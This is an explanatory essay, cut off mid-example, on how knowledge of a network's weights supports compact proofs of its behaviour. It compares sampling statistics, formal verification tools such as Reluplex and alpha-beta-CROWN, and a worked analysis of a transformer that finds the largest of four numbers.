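# How knowing a neural network's implementation helps to simplify it and bound its behaviour over all inputs

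## The claim, and what testing can and cannot show

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input (a sentence, an image, a list of numbers) into an output, such as a prediction, through many simple arithmetic steps. The arrangement of these steps is the network's architecture, and the numbers inside them are its weights. A toy network may have a few thousand weights, while a large language model has many billions. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs on a set of examples. A network that has to choose among several answers computes a score for each one, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

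Developers mostly learn what a trained network does by running it. They collect inputs, compare the network's outputs with the right answers, and report the accuracy, which is the share of inputs it got right. Strictly speaking, this gives them facts only about the inputs they tried. They usually want to know about the whole input space, which is every input the network might receive, together with how likely each one is if the question is about an average. Each extra word in a text multiplies the number of possible texts by the vocabulary size, so running the network on every input (an exhaustive check) is practical only for tiny problems.

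The weights are another source of evidence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer them into an algorithm that a person can follow. They want to find the network's implementation, the particular way its weights carry out the task, which cannot be determined from behaviour alone. For example, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, constructed one network with internal feedback loops and another that is a one-way chain. Both respond identically to their input at a chosen delay.

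Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) claim in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that knowing a network's specific implementation makes possible "less lossy simplifications of the model", and so more efficient reasoning about its performance over all possible inputs. A simplification is lossy if it discards part of what the network does. They compare this with knowing only the architecture or the training procedure. Architectures are so flexible that two networks with the same training and similar accuracy can have very different weights, and an argument from the architecture alone has to allow for all the possible weights.

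### A linear function with 2^100 inputs

The claim is easiest to see in a function so simple that it hardly deserves the name of network. Take 100 inputs x₁ to x₁₀₀, each either +1 or −1, and let

f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀,

where the w's are the weights. What is the largest output this function can produce?

There are 2^100 possible inputs, about 1.27 × 10^30. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would take roughly 40,000 years to try them all. The formula gives the maximum without this search. Each term wᵢxᵢ equals either |wᵢ| or −|wᵢ|, and changing one xᵢ doesn't affect any other term. So the sum is largest when every xᵢ has the same sign as its weight, and the maximum is |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀|. Calculating it exactly takes a hundred absolute values and ninety-nine additions.

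If all the weights are 1, the maximum output is 100. For random inputs, the output is the sum of 100 coin flips, each worth +1 or -1, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The largest output in a million draws will typically be about 48, and a million times as many draws would raise that to about 68. Only one of the 2^100 inputs gives 100, and a tester would find no sign of it in the sampled outputs.

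The example is an easy case for the claim, because the architecture already shows that the inputs don't interact, and the simplification is exact. Trained networks are harder because they contain non-linear steps, and someone has to find whatever structure their weights have.

### What sampling establishes

The same million draws that missed the maximum of f by 52 can estimate its average to within about 0.01. The typical error of a sample average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples N, here 10/1,000 = 0.01, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many samples. The formula does not depend on the size of the input space, so an average over 2^100 inputs is no harder to estimate than an average over a few thousand inputs with the same spread.

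Safety tests often find no failures. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/N. At any higher failure rate, a test with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) traces it to a standard exact limit for counts of successes and failures.

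A test with no failures often supports a weaker limit than it seems to. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the exact version of the rule of three to tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. No harmful output in 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful outputs, and none in 2,100 prompts gives 0.14%. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand has a 73% chance of producing no harmful output in a 313-prompt test, and reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. Even 100,000 runs can be too few to estimate a failure rate reliably. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) recorded no failures in that many runs for several combinations of a language model and a question template. By the rule of three, those runs support an upper limit of about 3 failures in 100,000, whereas "five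 nines" (99.999% success) allows 1.

All of this holds only for independent draws from one particular distribution of inputs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes the related point that a failure count is meaningful only alongside its sampling rule, the behaviour it targets and its criterion for error. Suppose an output of 100 counts as a failure in the linear example. Under random inputs the failure rate is 2^−100, which is negligible. But someone who has seen the weights and can choose the input can produce the failure on the first attempt.

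Testing does not depend on an explanation of the weights that could be wrong, and it works on any model that someone can run, including models far too large for anyone to explain. It is very hard to beat for measuring average performance on a known distribution, as people who work on proofs acknowledge. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan asked Gross, lead author of the 2024 paper, why one should not just sample some of the quantities that a proof has to bound. Gross called this a great approach and said he had started with proofs because he understood them better. Knowing the implementation is more useful for maxima, for failures too rare to turn up in a sample, and for inputs that someone chooses deliberately.

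### A proof in two parts

To turn knowledge of a network into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues split each proof into a calculation and an argument. The certificate computation, C, takes the weights and returns a number. The correctness argument, Q, shows that for any weights whatever this number is a valid bound, meaning that the true value cannot fall on the wrong side of it. The paper works with lower bounds on average performance, so Q has to establish, for every model M′ with the given architecture, that

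C(M′) ≤ the average score of M′ over the input space.

Running C on the actual network M then gives the bound b = C(M). In the linear example, b is an upper bound, C adds up the absolute values |wᵢ|, and Q is the observation that wᵢxᵢ can never exceed |wᵢ|.

An analyst uses an explanation of the network to design C. Because Q covers all possible weights, C returns a true bound even if the explanation is wrong, though the bound is then poor.

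Gross and colleagues measure proof length as the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions and multiplications, needed to run C on the network. They leave out Q because the list of weights alone is much longer than any reasonable Q. They also leave out the work of finding the explanation. Gross told Filan that a compact proof is one that is quick to check, not necessarily one that is easy to find. This matters when comparing a proof with an exhaustive check, because a proof that runs in seconds may have taken months of study to find.

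Tightness measures how close the bound comes to the truth. For accuracy it is the bound divided by the true accuracy, so a proof that a network is right at least 90% of the time, when it is really right 99% of the time, has a tightness of about 0.91. Two extreme cases mark out the range:

- The empty proof costs nothing and establishes that accuracy is at least 0%. Such a bound is vacuous: true of every network and useful for none.
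- The exhaustive check has a tightness of exactly 1, at the full cost of running every input.

If a perfectly accurate network is tested on some of its inputs and the rest are counted as wrong, the accuracy proved rises in a straight line with the number of inputs tested. Testing half of them proves an accuracy of at least 50% with half the computation. This takes no insight into the weights, so an explanation adds something only if it leads to a proof above the line, with a higher bound for the same computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a review of ways to judge interpretability work, describes a trade-off between tightness (how close the bound is to the true accuracy) and compactness (how little computation the proof needs), and says a good explanation improves the best available trade-off. In the main 2024 experiment, on a very small network that picks the largest of four numbers,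 one proof was far above the line. It guaranteed an accuracy of about 95% with a tiny fraction of the computation that an exhaustive check takes.

The strength of the bound depends on faithfulness, which is how closely the simplified description matches what the real network computes inside. A description can match the network's outputs perfectly without being faithful. In the interview, Gross gave the example of a network that finds the maximum of its inputs perfectly. "It computes the maximum" describes its behaviour without error but leaves out how the weights produce that result. Whatever part of the real network the description omits is the error term. To keep the bound valid, C gives the omitted parts the values that would hurt performance most, a procedure the paper calls pessimal ablation. A more faithful description omits less, so this worst-case assumption weakens the bound less.

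Testing 10,000 random inputs estimates any accuracy with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, but proving a lower bound on average accuracy is still useful for two reasons. First, these proofs divide the input space into cases and bound each case separately, so an analyst can reweight the cases afterwards and get a bound for a different distribution of inputs, which a sample drawn from the original distribution does not guarantee. Gross and colleagues warn that the new bound may be weak if the new distribution is far from the original. Second, a short proof with a tight bound is evidence that somebody has understood the network. Gross said in the interview that the project began as an attempt to get proofs about networks and turned into a way of grading explanations, partly because proofs were so hard to get.

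### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument for the claim runs as follows.

1. The weights, together with the architecture, fix what the network does on every input.
2. Trained weights often have regularities.
3. A regularity lets an analyst treat many inputs as one case.
4. A cheap calculation can bound whatever the simplified description omits.

Each of the four is open to doubt, but if all of them hold for a network, an analyst can reach a conclusion about every input with far less computation than running the network on every input.

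A network's weights determine its behaviour almost by definition, but this guarantees less than it seems to. Gross and colleagues prove their theorems for exact real numbers but run their computations in rounded arithmetic. They leave this gap to future work and expect existing methods to close it. A more serious worry is that the weights can determine an answer that nobody is able to work out. For networks in general, it is computationally hard to find the exact answer to a question about all inputs. The question also needs a formal statement. "The output is the largest of the inputs" is easy to state formally, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a helpful reply.

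Training rewards good outputs and does not require tidy weights, so whether a network has regularities is an empirical question. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of internal units that, when copied from a run on one input into a run on another, made the second run give the first run's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Language models also varied. On a grammatical task, GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, needed three of its attention heads (the components that move information between words), while five models with the same architecture needed two. These results count against assuming that an explanation of one network holds for another just because they are equally accurate,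 but not against expecting regularities, since a few components were enough in every network.

The step from a regularity to a smaller number of cases has a good general reason behind it. A network that copes with inputs it never met in training must be handling them much like inputs it did meet, and Gross agreed with Filan that compact proofs are possible only to the extent that networks do not treat every input specially. The trouble is that the similarity may be loose, and that non-linear steps make the parts of an input depend on one another. Consider a slightly larger function,

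g(x) = max(0, w·x) − max(0, v·x),

with two sets of weights, w and v. The sign of x₁ that makes the first part large may also make the second part large, which lowers the result, and which effect wins depends on the other 99 inputs. The argument that settled the linear case no longer finds the maximum. Gross described the same problem in real networks: with non-linearities between the matrices, an analyst who has to consider every way they might interact can end up doing as much work as running all the inputs.

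The most troublesome doubt is whether we can usefully bound the effect of what the description leaves out. Suppose that ten weights in the earlier linear function equal 1 and the other ninety equal 0.01. A natural simplification keeps the ten and drops the ninety. The dropped terms add up to at most 0.9, which is small next to the kept terms' maximum of 10. With 10,000 small weights instead of ninety, the dropped terms would typically add up to about 1, but they could reach 100, and a guarantee has to cover that worst case. The simplified description would still be fairly accurate on most inputs, but the bound on its error would be too large to be useful.

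In that example, some input does produce the worst case. Deeper networks add another source of looseness, because a quick calculation bounds each part separately and then assumes that all the parts are at their worst at once, even if no input could cause this. If v equals w in the function g, the output is 0 for every input. But bounding the two halves separately, with all weights at 1, shows only that the output lies between −100 and 100. Getting a tighter bound requires noticing that the halves cancel. The conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* show the effect in a trained network, for an error term that comes from multiplying four matrices together. Its exact size was about 1.8, but a recursive shortcut that avoided the full multiplication could only show that it was below about 97.

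This has so far prevented such proofs for language models of any size. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), on which Gross also worked, takes a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories and describes its internal activity as a sum of separate features, which in principle yields a proof automatically. The bounds are informative within a single block of neurons but vacuous for the whole model. According to the paper, better decompositions should shrink the errors. Gross and colleagues were less sure in 2024. They suspected that many networks have no short explanation a person could follow for why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. One remedy they suggested is to estimate how the errors typically behave instead of assuming the worst, but this would give up the guarantee.

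## Bounds that use the weights but not the learned algorithm

Neural network verification tools use every weight of a network, but nobody has to find out what algorithm those weights carry out. The user supplies a network, a condition on the inputs, and a condition on the outputs that describes a failure. The tool then searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the first condition and whose output meets the second. If the tool proves that none exists, the failure cannot happen on any input that meets the first condition.

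Most of this work concerns networks built from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron multiplies the values in the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies ReLU to the sum.

### Passing ranges through the network

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation. It starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for every neuron, one layer at a time:

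1. To get the largest possible weighted sum, multiply each positive weight by the top of the range it applies to and each negative weight by the bottom. To get the smallest possible sum, do the opposite.
2. Apply ReLU to both ends. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so a sum between l and u gives an output between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).
3. Use the new ranges as inputs to the next layer, and carry on to the output.

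In the previous section's terms, these steps are a certificate computation, and the correctness argument is that each step keeps the true value inside its range whatever the weights are. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and the result holds for infinitely many inputs.

The ranges can be far too wide. For example, a network might take an input x between −1 and 1, have two neurons that both compute ReLU(x + 1), and output the first minus the second. Its true output is always 0. Interval propagation finds that x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so each neuron's value lies between 0 and 2, and their difference lies between −2 and 2. The difference could be −2 only if x were −1 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. As with the function g earlier, bounding the two halves separately ignores that they share an input.

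Noticing that the two neurons have identical weights removes the whole error. This takes very little knowledge of the implementation, only a comparison of two rows of weights, and it removes more error in deeper networks. Suppose the next layer takes the output y, which the intervals place between −2 and 2, computes ReLU(y + 2) twice and subtracts one result from the other. The new range is −4 to 4. If the constant doubles at each layer, ten layers of this kind give a range of −1,024 to 1,024, although the true output is still 0.

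### Splitting each ReLU into two cases

An exact answer is possible because ReLU has two linear pieces, returning 0 for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. If we fix which piece each neuron uses, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can determine whether a failing input exists. But a network with n neurons has up to 2^n combinations of pieces to check, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

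*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that avoids most of these cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. The solver treats a neuron's values before and after ReLU as separate variables, and at first doesn't require the second to equal the ReLU of the first. It then repairs the mismatches one by one, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing that neuron five times. It also tightens the ranges with the interval rule above, and a neuron whose sum is certain to be positive or certain to be negative needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons settled all the others.

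They tried the solver on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. It receives five measurements of distance, angle and speed, and scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. Earlier certification work had tested lookup-table versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a failure between the tested points.

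| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
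| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |

The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations, and according to the paper, retraining will address it. Checking the first property took about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 2^300. General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simpler questions with a four-hour limit for each, the commercial solver Gurobi answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

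Better engineering can cut these times, but probably not for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a fast method for finding solutions would also be a fast method for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Checking is easy here: run the network once on the proposed counterexample. For the hard direction, they translated a well-known member of the family, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A clause whose three parts have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

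y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If at least one part is true, the ReLU returns 0 and y is 1. If all three are false, the ReLU returns 1 and y is 0. "Not C" is simply 1 − C. Now add up the y's for all n clauses. The total can reach n only if some choice satisfies every clause, so a tool that could always quickly say whether the output reaches n would solve 3-SAT. (Real inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and the full proof adds a few neurons to force each one close to an end.)

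NP-completeness is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method works for every network, but a particular trained network may still have regularities that make questions about it easy to answer.

### Straight-line bounds, with splits where they are too loose

Modern verifiers combine quickly computed bounds with case-splitting. The best known is alpha-beta-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It bounds each neuron's value with one linear function below it and another above it, rather than with a range of numbers. This preserves some of the information about shared inputs that intervals lose. In the example with x between −1 and 1, the sum x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU changes nothing and both neurons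 equal x + 1. The tool subtracts the two expressions and gets the right answer, 0, without comparing the neurons.

A wider input range makes the example harder. Let x lie between −2 and 2, so that z = x + 1 lies between −1 and 3 and the bend in ReLU matters. The lowest straight line that stays above ReLU over this range is ¾(z + 1). Below it, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will do. The output is therefore at most

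¾(z + 1) − αz.

With α = 0, the largest value of this expression is 3, no better than the interval method. With α = 1 it is 1, and with α = ¾ it is 0.75. By symmetry, the output lies between −0.75 and 0.75. The tool tunes such slopes by gradient ascent, making repeated small changes that improve the bound.

If the bound is still too loose, the tool uses branch and bound. It splits a neuron into its two cases, calculates new bounds for each, discards any case in which the new bounds rule out the failure, and splits the rest again. The "beta" part of the method builds the conditions of each split into the linear bounds. One split is enough in the example because the sign of z determines which case both neurons are in, so fixing it makes both linear and the difference exactly 0. In a real network, neurons that respond to different combinations of inputs may each need their own split, and the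 number of cases can grow exponentially.

### Merging neurons without losing the guarantee

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) makes the network smaller before verifying it. The smaller network's output is at least as high as the original's on every input, so any upper limit proved for the smaller network also holds for the original. This is close to the general strategy of simplifying a network and bounding the difference, except that a program does all of it.

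The method first splits each neuron into as many as four copies, which together do exactly what the neuron did. Each copy has outgoing weights of only one sign, and raising its value either always raises the final output or always lowers it. Two copies in the same layer can then merge if they agree in both respects. For neurons that raise the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights at each connection, and its outgoing weight is the sum of the two. In one of the paper's examples, this replaces the left side below with the right:

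8·ReLU(4a − b) + 4·ReLU(2a − 3b) ≤ 12·ReLU(4a − b).

The values a and b are outputs of an earlier ReLU layer, so they are never negative. Replacing 2 with 4 and −3 with −1 therefore cannot decrease the sum, and applying ReLU cannot reverse the order of the two results. At a = b = 1, the original gives 24 and the merged version gives 36. For neurons that lower the output, the method uses the smaller incoming weights instead.

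The merged network may be too coarse to prove the property. The verifier then returns an input on which the merged network fails, and running the original network on that input shows whether the failure is real. If it isn't, the method separates a neuron that seems to have contributed most to the difference and tries again. In the worst case, it undoes every merger and returns to the original network. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) illustrates this with a tiny network that outputs −6 for one input. Merging raises that output to 6, and one round of refinement lowers it to 1. If the goal were to prove that the output stays below 5, the first merged network would fail on this input, but the refined one would not.

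The savings on ACAS Xu were substantial but uneven. Elboher and colleagues posed 90 questions (two properties on each of the 45 networks) with a limit of 20 hours. The solver Marabou answered 35 alone and 58 with merging. On the questions that both versions answered, merging cut the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The networks on which it finally succeeded averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals, because the initial splitting adds so many, so the saving cannot come from a lower neuron count. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were easier because many of the original neurons remained merged.

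They also asked 900 questions about whether small changes to an input could alter the advice. On the questions that both versions solved, merging reduced the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds, with networks about a third of the original size. But Marabou solved only 805 of the 900 questions with merging, compared with 893 without it. Building, testing and refining a simplification that is too coarse to settle the question takes time, evidently sometimes more than the simplification saves.

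The ReLU(x + 1) example also shows that merging cannot exploit cancellation between neurons. Its two neurons are identical, but the rule does not allow them to merge because raising one raises the output and raising the other lowers it. If both had positive outgoing weights, say 3 and 2, they would merge without error into one neuron with outgoing weight 5.

Later work has added more ways to simplify a network. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds a way to delete neurons while keeping the bound valid, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a method that merges neurons with similar ranges over the inputs being considered. All of these methods choose neurons by a numerical criterion and can be applied without knowing what a neuron contributes to the task.

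### The scale of current problems

The 2026 competition had 30 sets of problems, with 553 networks and 3,618 questions. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million weights, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The verifier vibecheck came second, and its team says they created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that searches for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds without splitting, came ninth of thirteen.

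The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes some VGG-16 problems that change a single pixel of an image and others that allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Other networks with more than 60 million weights have only two or five inputs. Several benchmarks include transformers, the kind of architecture that language models use. The benchmark devoted to transformers has two image classifiers, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, which are right only about 60% of the time. Their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads because transformers are hard to verify. One benchmark uses a network of about 4,000 weights to classify sentences. None of the 30 benchmarks includes a language model that writes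 text.

Rounding can make results unreliable even at this scale. Katz and colleagues said that their solver's rounded arithmetic did not guarantee a correct result. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples that satisfied the conditions only within a small tolerance, so the judges could in principle count one tool as correct for proving a property and another as correct for "disproving" it. The organisers changed the rule in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

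### Around one input, or over all of them

Many of the competition's questions are about local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if it gives every other input within some small distance the same label. For the two image-classifying transformers, the input is an image made of 3,072 numbers, and each number may change by 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. That allows up to 3^3,072 different images, a number with 1,466 digits. A proof can cover all of them, which no amount of testing could. But the number of possible images of that size has 7,399 digits, so the proof covers only a tiny fraction of the input space and guarantees nothing about a new photograph.

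Verifying a random sample of images gives an estimate of how often the network is locally robust. This estimate has the limits of sampling described in the previous section, although each sample is now a small region instead of a point.

Proof time rises quickly as the region grows. In a small region most neurons stay on one side of zero and need no splitting, but in a larger region more of them can cross zero. At one of five test points on an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved local robustness in 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and in 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a distance of 0.1. They also tried to prove a global version, in which any two sufficiently close inputs anywhere in the input space must produce similar outputs. That proof involves two copies of the network, with twice as many ReLUs and no small region to limit them, and they completed it only for small networks.

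Some claims fall between these extremes. The collision-avoidance properties in the table cover wide regions of the input space. In some competition questions about aircraft maintenance, the predicted remaining life of a part must fall within a set range whenever the sensor readings are within certain ranges. Such claims are feasible when a network has few inputs, or when someone can describe exactly what should happen across a whole region.

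Unlike a claim about every input, a bound on accuracy allows for some failures, but a verifier could still prove such a bound. It would divide the input space into regions, try to prove that the network is right throughout each region, and add up the probabilities of the regions where the proof succeeds. The sum would be a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs. How long this takes depends largely on the choice of regions, and a poor choice could be as slow as checking every input. Someone who understands the network may be able to choose much better regions.

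### What the tools find in the weights

Gross and colleagues contrast their work with earlier verification, which they say mostly proves local robustness, using strategies that "tend to be derived by examining only the network architecture". These tools still use the weights. Interval propagation multiplies by them, and Reluplex needs them to check any property. The weights also influence the form of the proof. They affect which neurons need splitting, which slopes give the best bound and which neurons can be merged with little added error, so two networks with the same architecture can lead to very different calculations.

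These methods are designed without knowing what algorithm a particular network has learned. For example, alpha-beta-CROWN bounds ReLU with straight lines, and choosing to do so didn't require studying any particular network. When the program runs, it does find facts about a specific network, but they are mostly small ones, such as that a certain neuron is never negative in a certain region. It doesn't find that a group of neurons together carries out some step of a task, so it can't use that to treat a large set of inputs as one case.

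The two approaches overlap. The certificate computations in the 2024 paper hold for any weights, just as interval propagation does, and differ mainly in that people designed them after studying a trained network. Bounds based on an understanding of the network can also be loose, since small errors compound in hand-built proofs too. The benefit of that understanding is hard to judge because the main baseline in the 2024 paper is the exhaustive check, not a modern verifier. The comparison measures how much computation an explanation saves over running every input, but not how much of that saving a general tool could have achieved by itself.

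## A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers: checking fewer inputs

The main 2024 experiment used a network that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Gross and colleagues wanted the simplest setting for testing whether reasoning about a network can take less computation than running it on every input. Four numbers was the longest input they could still check exhaustively, and that check gave them the true accuracy to compare each bound with.

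The network is a transformer with one layer and one attention head, without the blocks of neurons that a language model applies after attention. Each input number is a token, which the network represents internally as a list of 32 numbers. The network has 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. Each copy was trained on 384,000 random sequences, about 2.3% of the possible ones, in less than an hour on an ordinary processor. On average, the copies were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

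### How the network computes its answer

The network gives its answer at the last position, so the last token has a special role. The calculation has four steps:

1. Each position gets a list of 32 numbers, which is the sum of one list for the token and one for the position.
2. The attention head computes a score for each of the four positions, using the list at that position and the list at the last position.
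3. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁ to s₄ into shares of attention that add up to 1. The share of position i is e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of all four such terms, so a score that is one point higher means about 2.7 times the attention.
4. The head averages the four lists according to their shares and transforms the result. The network adds this to the list at the last position, and a final matrix turns the total into 64 logits, one for each possible answer.

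Write xᵢ for the list at position i. With the learned matrices Q, K, V, O and U, steps 2 to 4 become

sᵢ = x₄ Q Kᵀ xᵢᵀ / √32

logits = (share₁·x₁ + share₂·x₂ + share₃·x₃ + share₄·x₄) V O U + x₄ U.

An analyst can multiply neighbouring matrices together in advance, and the network then separates into three paths:

- The QK path (Q Kᵀ) determines how much attention each token receives.
- The OV path (V O U) determines what a token adds to each logit if it receives attention.
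- The direct path (x₄ U) skips the attention head and adds an amount that depends only on the last token.

Gross and colleagues also separate the effect of a token from the effect of its position. This leaves five tables of numbers. The first, 64 by 64, gives the score of every token for every possible last token. The second gives what each token adds to each logit, and the third gives what the direct path adds. Two much smaller tables hold corrections for position.

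The five tables reproduce the network's logits exactly on every input because they come from multiplying out the same matrices in a different order. This rewriting works for any weights the architecture could have. It also gives a much shorter description of the network's behaviour. The tables have 12,800 entries, whereas a complete record would list 64 logits for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion numbers. Gross and colleagues call this kind of count the "unexplained dimensionality" of a proof, which is roughly how many numbers have to be looked up because the proof doesn't explain them.

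### What the weights revealed

To find out what the network had learned, Gross and colleagues examined the entries of the tables. For the QK table they used singular value decomposition, which splits any table into a sum of simpler tables, each the product of one column and one row. The size of each simpler table is called its singular value. The largest was about 7,800 and the second largest about 13, so one simpler table accounts for nearly all of the QK table.

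The column of that piece, which corresponds to the last token, is almost constant, so the last token has very little influence on where the attention goes. The row rises steadily with the size of the token being scored, by about 1.24 points per unit. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, each token receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the token one below it, and about 140 times as much as the token four below it.

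In the OV table, a token's entry for its own logit is on average 21.7 higher than the other entries in its row, so a token that receives attention mostly raises the logit for that same number. For tokens below about 7, some other entry in the row is the largest. This matters little because the largest number is below 7 in only 2,401 sequences (0.014% of the total).

The remaining tables contribute little. Entries of the direct path have an average size of about 2.5. When Gross and colleagues set the position corrections in the scores to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

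The model has therefore learned to give most of its attention to the largest token and copy it. All 151 copies of the model work this way. They are weakest on inputs such as three 49s and a 50. The 50 receives 3.4 units of attention and the 49s receive 3 between them, so the 50 gets only 53% of the total. Small irregularities in the other tables could then change the answer to 49.

### The cost of running every sequence

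There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Gross told Filan that running the model on all of them takes a minute or a minute and a half. According to the paper, this takes about 2^47 FLOPs, or 1.4 × 10^14.

That figure looks high. It works out to 8.4 million operations per sequence, but a direct count gives about 68,000 additions and multiplications for one run of this network, which would make the total about 2^40. The cubic proof described below takes far fewer operations than either total.

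The cost rises extremely quickly with the length of the input. For a vocabulary of v tokens, sequences of k tokens and lists of d numbers, it grows in proportion to

v^(k+1) · k · d,

because there are v^k sequences and each takes about v·k·d operations. A fifth token multiplies the cost by 64 × 5/4 = 80. Going from four tokens to ten multiplies it by 64⁶ × 10/4, or about 1.7 × 10^11, which brings the published figure to about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOPs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. So an exhaustive check of a network that finds the largest of ten small numbers would cost about as much as training a leading language model of 2023. If the published figure is a hundred times too high, two more tokens make up the difference.

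### Letting one sequence stand for many

Gross told Filan that he looked for proofs by first setting a limit on how much computation they could take. For this proof, the computation could grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size. That is enough to consider every combination of three tokens, so he had to decide which three mattered most. The proof uses the largest token, the last token and one other.

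A pure sequence has at most three different tokens: the largest, the last, and one smaller token that may appear more than once. For example, (12, 12, 50, 48) is pure, but (49, 12, 50, 48) is not, because it has two tokens besides the largest and the last, 49 and 12. The proof shows that if the network is right on both (49, 49, 50, 48) and (12, 12, 50, 48), it must also be right on (49, 12, 50, 48).

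This follows from the way softmax averages. The network predicts 50 if the logit for 50 is higher than the logit for every wrong answer. Pick one wrong answer. Let gᵢ be the amount by which the token at position i would favour that answer over 50 if it had all the attention, with the direct path's contribution included. Let aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) be the token's attention before softmax turns it into a share. The wrong answer's lead over 50 is then

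(a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + a₄g₄) / (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄).

The bottom line is always positive, so the sign of the lead depends only on the top line, which is a plain sum with one term for each token. Let F be the sum of the terms for 50 and 48, which all three sequences share, and let c(t) be the term for any other token t. The top lines are

- F + 2c(49) for (49, 49, 50, 48),
- F + c(49) + c(12) for (49, 12, 50, 48),
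- F + 2c(12) for (12, 12, 50, 48).

The second is the average of the first and third. If the first and third are negative, so is the second, and the wrong answer also scores below the correct one in the mixed sequence. The same holds for every other wrong answer. Position corrections make the average a weighted one, but the conclusion still holds. Gross and colleagues prove a more general version and describe it as a convexity property of softmax.

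The pure-sequence argument accounts for the attention each token actually receives, so it gives a better bound than using only the fact that an average cannot exceed its largest member. That fact shows that the wrong answer's lead is at most the largest gᵢ, the value it would have if the most harmful token received all the attention. This bound guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%, because a network that gave no attention to the largest token would get the answer wrong.

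### One sequence by hand

The average values from the tables are enough to work through the example if we ignore the small contributions of the direct path and position. If 50 receives an attention of 1, then 49 receives 0.29, 48 receives 0.084, and 12 receives practically nothing.

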